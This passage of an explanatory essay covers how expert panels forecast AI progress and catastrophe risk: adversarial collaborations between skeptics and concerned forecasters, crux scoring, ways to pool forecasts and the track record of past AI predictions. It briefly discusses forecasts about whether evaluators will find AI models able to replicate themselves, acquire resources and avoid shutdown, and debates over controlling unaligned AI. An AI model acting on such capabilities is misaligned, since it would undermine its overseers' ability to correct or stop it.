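The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move toward the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk that spring, after GPT-4 came out, not to anything the skeptics had said. One skeptic herded, doubling an estimate because most people's were higher.

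### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the groups' disagreement. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. In a final survey, both sides listed much the same arguments for each position, which counts against this explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because they never directly asked participants whether the other group had understood them, and some participants complained of being misunderstood.

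The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but these differences explained little of the gap. Resolving any single question the project examined would not close much of it.

Different expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned gave these bad outcomes a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%.

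The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, including different ideas about what counts as good evidence. Skeptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and to expect the world to change slowly. They listed the steps that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the steps that would all have to go right for it to survive. This choice can affect a forecast more than any fact about AI. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The skeptic would then put the chance of extinction at 3%, while the concerned participant would put the chance of survival at 3%.

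### Value of information

To compare cruxes, the project needed a way to measure how much an answer should change someone's mind. An event is a poor crux if it would be startling but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose a person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux, a question whose answer would change that estimate. A yes, which has a 20% chance, would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

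The project measured the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the old estimate is p and the new one is s, then

D = s × log(s/p) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

This is how much a person who now believes s expects to gain by reporting s instead of p, under a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 10, a yes gives D = 0.0536 and a no gives D = 0.0025. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

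0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, the most this person could gain, so the crux provides about 5% of the possible information. The result is similar with the Brier score, where zero is perfect. The crux would improve the person's expected score on the catastrophe question from 0.188 to 0.179, about 5% of the way to zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to show how informative the median concerned participant's own best crux was. The median skeptic's best crux provided about 10% of the possible information. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many skeptics gave tiny probabilities, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

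Some popular topics were no help in resolving the main dispute. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the skeptics gave it 10%. Yet learning the answer wouldn't change the median person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group. A council that chose questions only by the largest gap between forecasts would have chosen this one.

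Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, each group's most informative one was about its own peers. The concerned group would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, but the same news wouldn't move the median skeptic at all. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or higher. Participants may have assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Still, a council should look for the event behind such a change, because the other side has no reason to trust the same people.

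### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much smaller the council should expect a disagreement to be once the answer is known:

gap now − (chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no)

A positive value means that the two people should end up closer together. A negative one means that they should end up further apart.

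The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting a ten-minute version of the same question.

Take Blake, the code name of a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluator found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake thought a yes had a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The institute combined these into 22%, so the expected gap is

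0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6

That is about one point less than before. On the project's logarithmic scale, the expected reduction is 5.35%, which is the source of the headline finding that the best crux closes about 5% of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues give an expected gap of 21.48 points, apparently by applying this 5.35% to the 22.7.)

Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the crux one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people who follow Bayes' rule can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, the gap falls to 20.9 points. So the 5% partly reflects the chance that Yael is too confident that evaluators will find these abilities.

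The question about alignment researchers would instead widen the gap between the median pair by about 10%, because the answer was likely to be no, and a no would make only the concerned person more worried.

These figures are rough. The institute asked participants only for their estimates after a yes and calculated the estimates after a no from their other answers. It also dropped 13 logically inconsistent forecasts. For one question, about AI causing two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate after a yes was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so the same event was a reason to worry more in the first version and less in the second. A council using these measures should allow more than ten minutes for each question.

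### A crux that now has an answer

One of the 33 short questions asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model settled the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026. The answer is therefore yes, although under the rules a panel at Open Philanthropy would have to confirm it.

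The skeptics' median forecast for this was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%, so the skeptics were closer. Their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.81, both worse than the score for a 50% forecast. One question isn't enough to tell which group forecasts AI better, but it's interesting that the group more worried about AI thought this less likely.

The answer should barely affect the main dispute. Participants had said that if the answer were yes, their median estimates of catastrophe would be 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the skeptics, the same as the two groups' medians at the end of the project.

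Many of the other cruxes can't be settled yet. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens, and several of the cruxes depend on surveys planned for that year. The METR question can stay open until December 31, 2030.

### The joint article by the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

In November 2025 the two teams published a list of 11 points of agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in the magazine Asterisk. They say the idea came out of a two-day workshop that July. People from both teams had looked for near-term disagreements that they felt strongly about and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with the others, who revised it until it represented their views.

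The first five points are mostly about what AI will do. The authors agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within the decade. They define strong AGI as systems that can do almost everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They think AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably by the end of 2029. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

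The sixth point is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values and expectations. The other points mostly concern policy. They include support for independent audits and more expertise in government, and opposition to giving current AI control over critical systems. Another is that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

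The article leaves the main dispute open. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagreed about how well benchmark scores reflect ability at real work, and about whether AI that automates AI research would cause explosive progress or run into a shortage of real-world data. Kapoor and Narayanan had more confidence in methods for controlling unaligned AI, which the *AI 2027* authors thought would fail as the AI became superhuman.

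The article's claims are too imprecise for a council to test as forecasts. It says "we believe it is possible" that AI will master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that nobody would be very surprised by a failed flight booking. Neither statement can turn out false. Apart from the dates for strong AGI, the article gives hardly any numbers that a council could score.

The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months later, OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem. That prediction looks wrong, but a defender could say that mathematics isn't science or that the model didn't work independently. Resolution criteria would have decided both points in advance. The Asterisk article does say that the authors were working together on metrics to tell their two futures apart, and those would bring them closer to a test.

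### How these discussions go wrong

People who want to get along may write sentences that everyone can sign despite their disagreements. According to a note under the first point in the joint article, the *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI. Readers who skip the notes will think the teams agree more than they do. A moderator can guard against this by privately asking each member for a probability on every agreed sentence before it is published. This could reveal, for example, that two members who both accept that AI will "probably" do something give it probabilities of 55% and 95%.

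The opposite danger is polarization. In many experiments, people who already leaned the same way became more extreme after talking to each other. Dividing a council into teams that prepare separately creates the conditions for this. The two groups in the 2023 project didn't move apart, perhaps because so much of the discussion was between the groups. Their labels may not have helped, though. One "skeptic" objected that they were concerned about the risk too, and another said that even 1% was high.

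Arguments over definitions can take up a whole session. Kapoor and Narayanan object that intelligence isn't measurable on a single scale and prefer to talk about power. The AI Futures Project answers that nobody needs an exact definition of size to know that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, or of intelligence to know that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. Both points are reasonable, but a council can't use either to predict what will happen next year.

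The teams have the same trouble with facts about the present. One study found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the low share of hours as a reason to doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. The *AI 2027* team replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. More data on hours wouldn't settle the argument, because they disagree about what "fast" should mean.

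It usually helps to set aside a disputed word like "superintelligence" and ask what each side expects to observe. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. The *AI 2027* team sees no reason why human forecasters should be near the limit of forecasting ability. The 2023 project asked a similar question about whether AI would beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. A council could run the same contest every year without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

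How the question defines a bad outcome still matters. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he found the focus on extinction confusing. He thought extinction might be a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with his views could look moderate when asked about extinction but deeply worried when asked about extremely bad outcomes.

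Finally, readers can mistake agreement on policy for agreement on facts. Kapoor and Narayanan consider common ground on policy more important than common beliefs, which makes sense if the aim is to pass a law. But people can support audits because they think superintelligence may arrive in 2030, or because they think ordinary software companies should face audits too. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response. A council that reports unanimous support for audits should state alongside it how far apart its members' forecasts are.

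### Two interpretations of the low convergence

The method may have failed in 2023. The participants worked online for eight weeks and never met in person as part of the project, and the concerned group put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics. Nobody can score the main question until 2100, so there was little reward for getting it right. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest trying fewer people who work well together, with more time and a research team to support them. They also admit better cruxes may exist. Because the project had no comparison group, nobody can say whether its rules worked better than ordinary conversation.

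The other interpretation is that the project correctly found a disagreement that conversation couldn't resolve. Participants heard many arguments but got little new evidence about what AI will do. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance also can't consistently expect to change their mind very much, because the chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1% can be at most one in ten. On this view, the useful result is knowing that participants disagree mostly about the long term and how much to trust theoretical arguments, and only a little about what will happen by 2030. The 2025 workshop supports this, since different people looked for near-term disagreements and couldn't find them either.

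The second interpretation seems more convincing for a question as remote as extinction by 2100, but adversarial collaboration could still work on AI news. Killingsworth and Kahneman could settle much of their dispute because the data already existed. Many disputes about a laboratory's announcement fall between these two cases, with evidence likely to arrive within a year or two. A council can reasonably expect its members to move closer on why OpenAI's loss fell, even if they disagree as much as before about extinction.

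## Combining the answers and reporting disagreement

Council members will usually still disagree after a discussion, but most readers want one number. In an invented example, five members forecast whether Congress will subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report by June 30, 2027, and their final answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The council's forecast could be anywhere from 5% to 19%, depending on how the organizer combines these answers.

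### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean is 97 / 5, or about 19%, and 12 of those 19 points come from the one member who answered 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%.

Another common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The organizer multiplies all five members' odds and takes the fifth root:

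(0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.135

Dividing 0.135 by 1.135 turns these odds back into a probability, 12%. The argument for this method is that new evidence multiplies odds under Bayes' rule. Moving from 2% to 1% then counts as much as moving from 67% to 50%, because both changes cut the odds by about half.

The methods react differently when one member gives a more extreme answer:

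| Method | Original answers | Highest answer is 95%, not 60% | Lowest answer is 0.01%, not 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19% | 26% | 19% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12% | 18% | 4% |

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0% regardless of the other answers, so an organizer who uses the geometric mean should set a minimum allowed answer above 0%.

The organizer should choose how to combine the forecasts before seeing them. Otherwise someone who wants the subpoena can pick a valid method that gives "almost one in five", and someone who opposes it can pick another that gives 10%. The median is a sensible default for a small council because one careless answer can't move it far. But it gives little weight to a member who knows something the others don't, so it's worth finding out why one person answered 60%. They may have heard that a committee is drafting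 the subpoena, or thought a letter requesting the report would count.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the council's forecast of 12% (odds of 0.135) becomes 5% (odds of 0.050).

To see why this can help, suppose two members both start at 50%, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that lowers their forecast to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. The average of the two forecasts is still 20%, because each reflects only one piece of evidence. Squaring the pooled odds gives the correct 1 to 16.

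If both members had read the same article, though, the right answer would be 20%, and squaring the odds would count the article twice. This makes extremizing unsafe for most councils on AI news, because their members tend to rely on the same sources and have just spent an hour or more telling each other what they know.

The evidence fits this explanation. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that extremizing improved combined forecasts about world politics in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. But Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that extremizing helped ordinary teams more than teams of superforecasters, who shared more information.

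Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose only 5% of similar demands lead to a subpoena, and two members independently find reasons to raise their estimates from 5% to 10%. Someone with both reasons should answer 19%. Extremizing their shared 10% with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 4%, because the formula treats 50% as the starting point.

A council could estimate the best power from its own record once it has enough resolved questions. Until then, it should probably publish the ordinary pooled forecast. In the subpoena example, the extremized forecast of 5% would have a better expected Brier score than 12% only if the real chance were below about 8%.

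### Cooke's classical model

All these methods count every member equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed an alternative, now called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizer already knows or will soon learn, and their results determine how much weight each gets on the real questions.

For each test question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

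The model gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these percentages by at least as much as this expert did. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give a range and a middle value for ten test questions. Nine of the correct answers fall inside Ana's ranges, five below her middle value and four above it, and the tenth is above her range. Her calibration score is 0.68. Only four fall inside Ben's ranges, two on each side of his middle value, while three are below his ranges and three are above. His calibration score is 0.002. Even if Ben's information score is twice Ana's because his ranges are narrower, she gets more than 99% of the combined weight.

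Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the model on 33 studies, using 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 studies. This is good evidence that test questions can reveal something useful about experts, but Colson and Cooke measured success as calibration multiplied by information, which the model is designed to maximize. Equal weighting was better calibrated on the unused questions, but performance weighting scored higher overall because its forecasts were about twice as informative. Robert Clemen (2008) had objected that the method's apparent success came partly from scoring it on the same questions that set the weights. His own check found no clear advantage over equal weights.

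The test questions should resemble the real ones, and for AI news it's hard to find ten questions with known answers that resemble "will Congress issue this subpoena?" An organizer could ask about unpublished benchmark scores, but skill at guessing those is weak evidence that someone knows about Congress. Ten questions would also add more than an hour of work at the pace of LEAP's experts. The model is more promising for a standing council that often forecasts the same kind of quantity, such as benchmark scores or training costs, and can reuse the weights.

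### Combining ranges

When members forecast a quantity, the organizer also has to combine their ranges. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent forecast several economic measures and estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

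For the main results, the researchers took the median of the respondents' low values (each set so that the result had a 10% chance of falling below it), and did the same for the middle and high values. This gave a range of 1.2% to 5.5% for the economists' forecasts of annual US economic growth in the five years to 2030, assuming rapid AI progress. The researchers also fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and averaged those distributions, which gave a range of 1.2% to 6.4%.

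The second range is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement as well as each one's uncertainty. The difference can be much larger in a divided council. If two members are sure that growth will be close to 1% and two are sure it will be close to 5%, taking the median of each value gives a narrow range around 3%, which all four consider wrong. Averaging their distributions instead gives peaks near 1% and 5%. Karger and colleagues prefer the medians for accuracy, citing evidence that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a badly calibrated one. They use the averages to study disagreement.

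### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

Two people who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what the economy will do if it does. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement about AI's economic effects was of the first kind. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the averaged forecasts into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, the shares were:

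| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Almost all of the rest comes from disagreement about the effects of a given pace of progress. The same is true for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, where disagreement about effects makes up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about pace makes up 0.2%.

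The economists did disagree about the pace. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This had little effect on their growth forecasts because they didn't expect the pace to change growth much. Their median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, and both expect 3% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by 0.3 points. If both instead expected 20% growth from rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 5.4 points. So the finding doesn't refute Cunningham's claim for people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

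Another limit is that each scenario combined several abilities, from research and coding to robotics, so two economists who assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI systems. The analysis would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because the economists who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The analysis also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. That probably made only a small difference, because the growth forecasts for the two were close.

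A council can do a simpler version by hand. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Their overall forecasts are both 2.4%, so they would appear to agree in a report that printed only those figures. To separate their views on AI from their views on the economy, the organizer can recalculate both forecasts using the average probability of rapid progress, 25%. Ana's forecast falls to 2.25% and Ben's rises to 3.0%.

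### What to publish

A council's report needs enough detail for a reader to see what the members disagreed about and to score them later. For the subpoena question, it might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Will a committee of the US Congress issue a subpoena to Anthropic for METR's unredacted report by June 30, 2027? A letter or an informal request doesn't count. |
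| First estimates | 1%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 70% |
| Final estimates | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60%; median 10% |
| Main reason for a low forecast | Committees usually ask for documents informally first, and Anthropic may cooperate. |
| Main reason for a high forecast | Several members of the new Congress campaigned on AI, and a subpoena needs no presidential signature. |
| Interests | The member who answered 60% works for a group that supports the subpoena. The median without them is 7.5%. |
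| What would change the result | A scheduled hearing on the report would raise most forecasts. Publication of the redacted evidence would lower them all. |

With five members, listing every estimate takes less space than describing the spread. For a larger group, the organizer could print the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, plus the lowest and highest. A chart is better if the answers form two clusters, because a range can't show the gap between them.

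Members should approve the wording of their own reasons. If the report also lists what each member said would change their mind, readers can update the forecast when news arrives, without waiting for the council to meet again.

### The dispute over the fifth LEAP survey

Summaries can mislead even when the full report contains all of this. On February 23, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fifth survey with a blog post about the main findings. Respondents were asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In the post, the institute described superforecasters as "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

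Good Judgment objected that the post left out an important passage from the full report, in which the institute explained that respondents disagreed about what beating the score would mean. Many thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but poorly on geopolitics. Others thought the test favored AI, because the superforecasters' score came from a single round in 2024 while developers could keep submitting new models.

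The respondents' written reasons show why that second point matters. With enough attempts, a model could pass the mark by luck. If 20 models each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, for example, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Some superforecasters may therefore have given an early date because they thought the test was easy to beat, and "bullish" describes that view poorly. But one superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be brutally hard for AI.

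The institute's post gave accurate dates and mentioned that "the significance of that achievement is debated", but it left out the reasons for the disagreement, which readers needed to interpret the dates. One more sentence would have been enough to explain why people disagreed. This was the second LEAP summary with a problem, after the one that presented predicted votes for "rapid progress" as a probability.

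The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have replied directly. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would deal with the complaint about the old score. The institute also wrote that its results fit parity better than a win for AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the objection to the 2024 comparison and added that adjusting for it becomes less reliable every month.

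### The Swift Centre's forecast of deliberate delays

Other people may also use a council's pooled forecast in their own calculations. In late 2026 the funder Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel from the Swift Centre, an organization of professional forecasters, to estimate whether "pacing" would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Pacing means deliberately slowing development, either voluntarily or because a government requires it. TED-AI means AI systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

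*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), a short post by Oscar, reports the results and links to every forecaster's reasons. The forecasters considered delays of at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months and gave separate answers for pacing required by the US government and for deliberate pacing of any kind. The headline figure is a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind causes a delay of a year or more.

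The forecasters split into two groups on whether the US government would cause a delay of at least a month. Four gave it a 25–30% chance and four gave it 55–70%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all be around 40–50%, a range that no forecaster chose. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act.

For longer delays, much of the disagreement was about how quickly Chinese companies would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and how likely the two countries were to make a deal. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. They also noted that an industry-wide slowdown might need government action, which would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe.

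Oscar then added the forecast to a timeline that had assumed no such delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had given TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author, if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. For each author, Oscar shifted a distribution of arrival dates from an earlier run of their model to match the new forecasts. He then added a delay drawn at random from the Swift panel's pooled forecast for any deliberate pacing, filling in the values between the four thresholds. This made the median arrival date seven to nine months later.

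That is larger than the median delay of about four months because the average delay matters more here. The average was about eight months because a few possible delays were very long. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no delay and a 40% chance of a 20-month delay, so the median delay is zero and the average is eight months. If TED-AI would otherwise be equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, this delay moves the median date back by eight months.

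The calculation may count some delay twice. Lifland and colleagues' forecast already allows for as much pacing as in the recent past, and some of the Swift forecasters thought existing voluntary measures might have guaranteed a one-month delay.

A bigger problem is that the calculation makes pacing equally likely on every timeline. Oscar notes this assumption and expects it to be wrong, since governments would have more time to pass laws if TED-AI arrived later. He also sees an opposite effect, because a faster timeline would be more frightening and make pacing seem more urgent. Suppose the chance of a one-year delay is 10% if TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2027 and 28% if it would arrive later, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is still 19%, but using that figure for every date nearly doubles the chance of a one-year delay in the 2027 case. The forecasters could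 have avoided this by giving a separate forecast for each case.

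## How accurate expert panels have been about AI

The weight a council's forecast deserves depends partly on how accurate earlier panels have been, and scoring a panel requires someone to rule on what happened. In 2019 the forecasting company Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to make these rulings. Its members were researchers with technical training in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a ruling.

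The company wanted the council to settle questions that no benchmark or news report could. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play superhuman Othello after learning only from games against itself. The method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could very probably have produced such a program, but nobody had bothered to build one. Read strictly, the forecast was wrong, even though the forecaster was right about the technology. The council could instead have judged whether anyone could have built the program with the technology of 2020.

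The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was meant to have at least five members from different organizations, who would meet about once a quarter, decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote and publish the verdicts. They didn't have to give reasons, which would have made their mistakes hard to spot. Projects that submitted a form called *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* were supposed to hear within a week whether the council could take their question. The council began as a trial and seems to have gradually stopped operating without ever regularly settling questions for forecasting projects.

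Later projects have mostly judged the outcomes of their own questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland judged the outcomes and chose the scoring method for a 2025 survey in which he was also a forecaster. He dealt with this by staying anonymous on the leaderboard.

Who runs a test can matter as much as who makes the ruling. In the same survey, the starting score of 24% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. The rise was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's starting score, or 22 points from Epoch AI's.

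### The early record

The oldest forecasts don't show a consistent bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT came out and judged them "just right" overall.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed the 69 that had clear answers and found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and economic measures. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a version of the same review, when forecasts were too high, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the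 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Errors in forecasting AI benchmark scores became well known through a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran in 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a MATH score of 12.7% by mid-2022, but the result was 50.3%.

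For the second year, Steinhardt also published his own forecasts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he did well on both. He ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself, followed by AI experts, superforecasters, and then the Hypermind forecasters. He had previously thought, from hallway conversations, that experts did worse than generalists. Experts may do better when they have to write down a number and can win a little money for accuracy, although the experts who volunteer may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

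### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt was writing in 2023, so he had to guess how accurate some of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions of scores in 2024 would be. The predictions came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

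Both groups thought the AI results that occurred were unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to them:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
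| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a 9% chance to something that then happens, but will not usually do so four times out of four. The experts did better here, but their 8.6% for the olympiad result was still a poor forecast.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the worst, while a comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant. This tie is weak evidence about their accuracy on AI, because the questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely changed.

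That also helps explain why individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. With that improvement, there was weak evidence that the group beat the no-change rule, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute also found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. A council therefore can't settle an argument about extinction by checking which side predicted benchmark results more accurately.

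### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the year, and 421 responded. They were not a panel of senior experts. They came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In a review written with the organizers, Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

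| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
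| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

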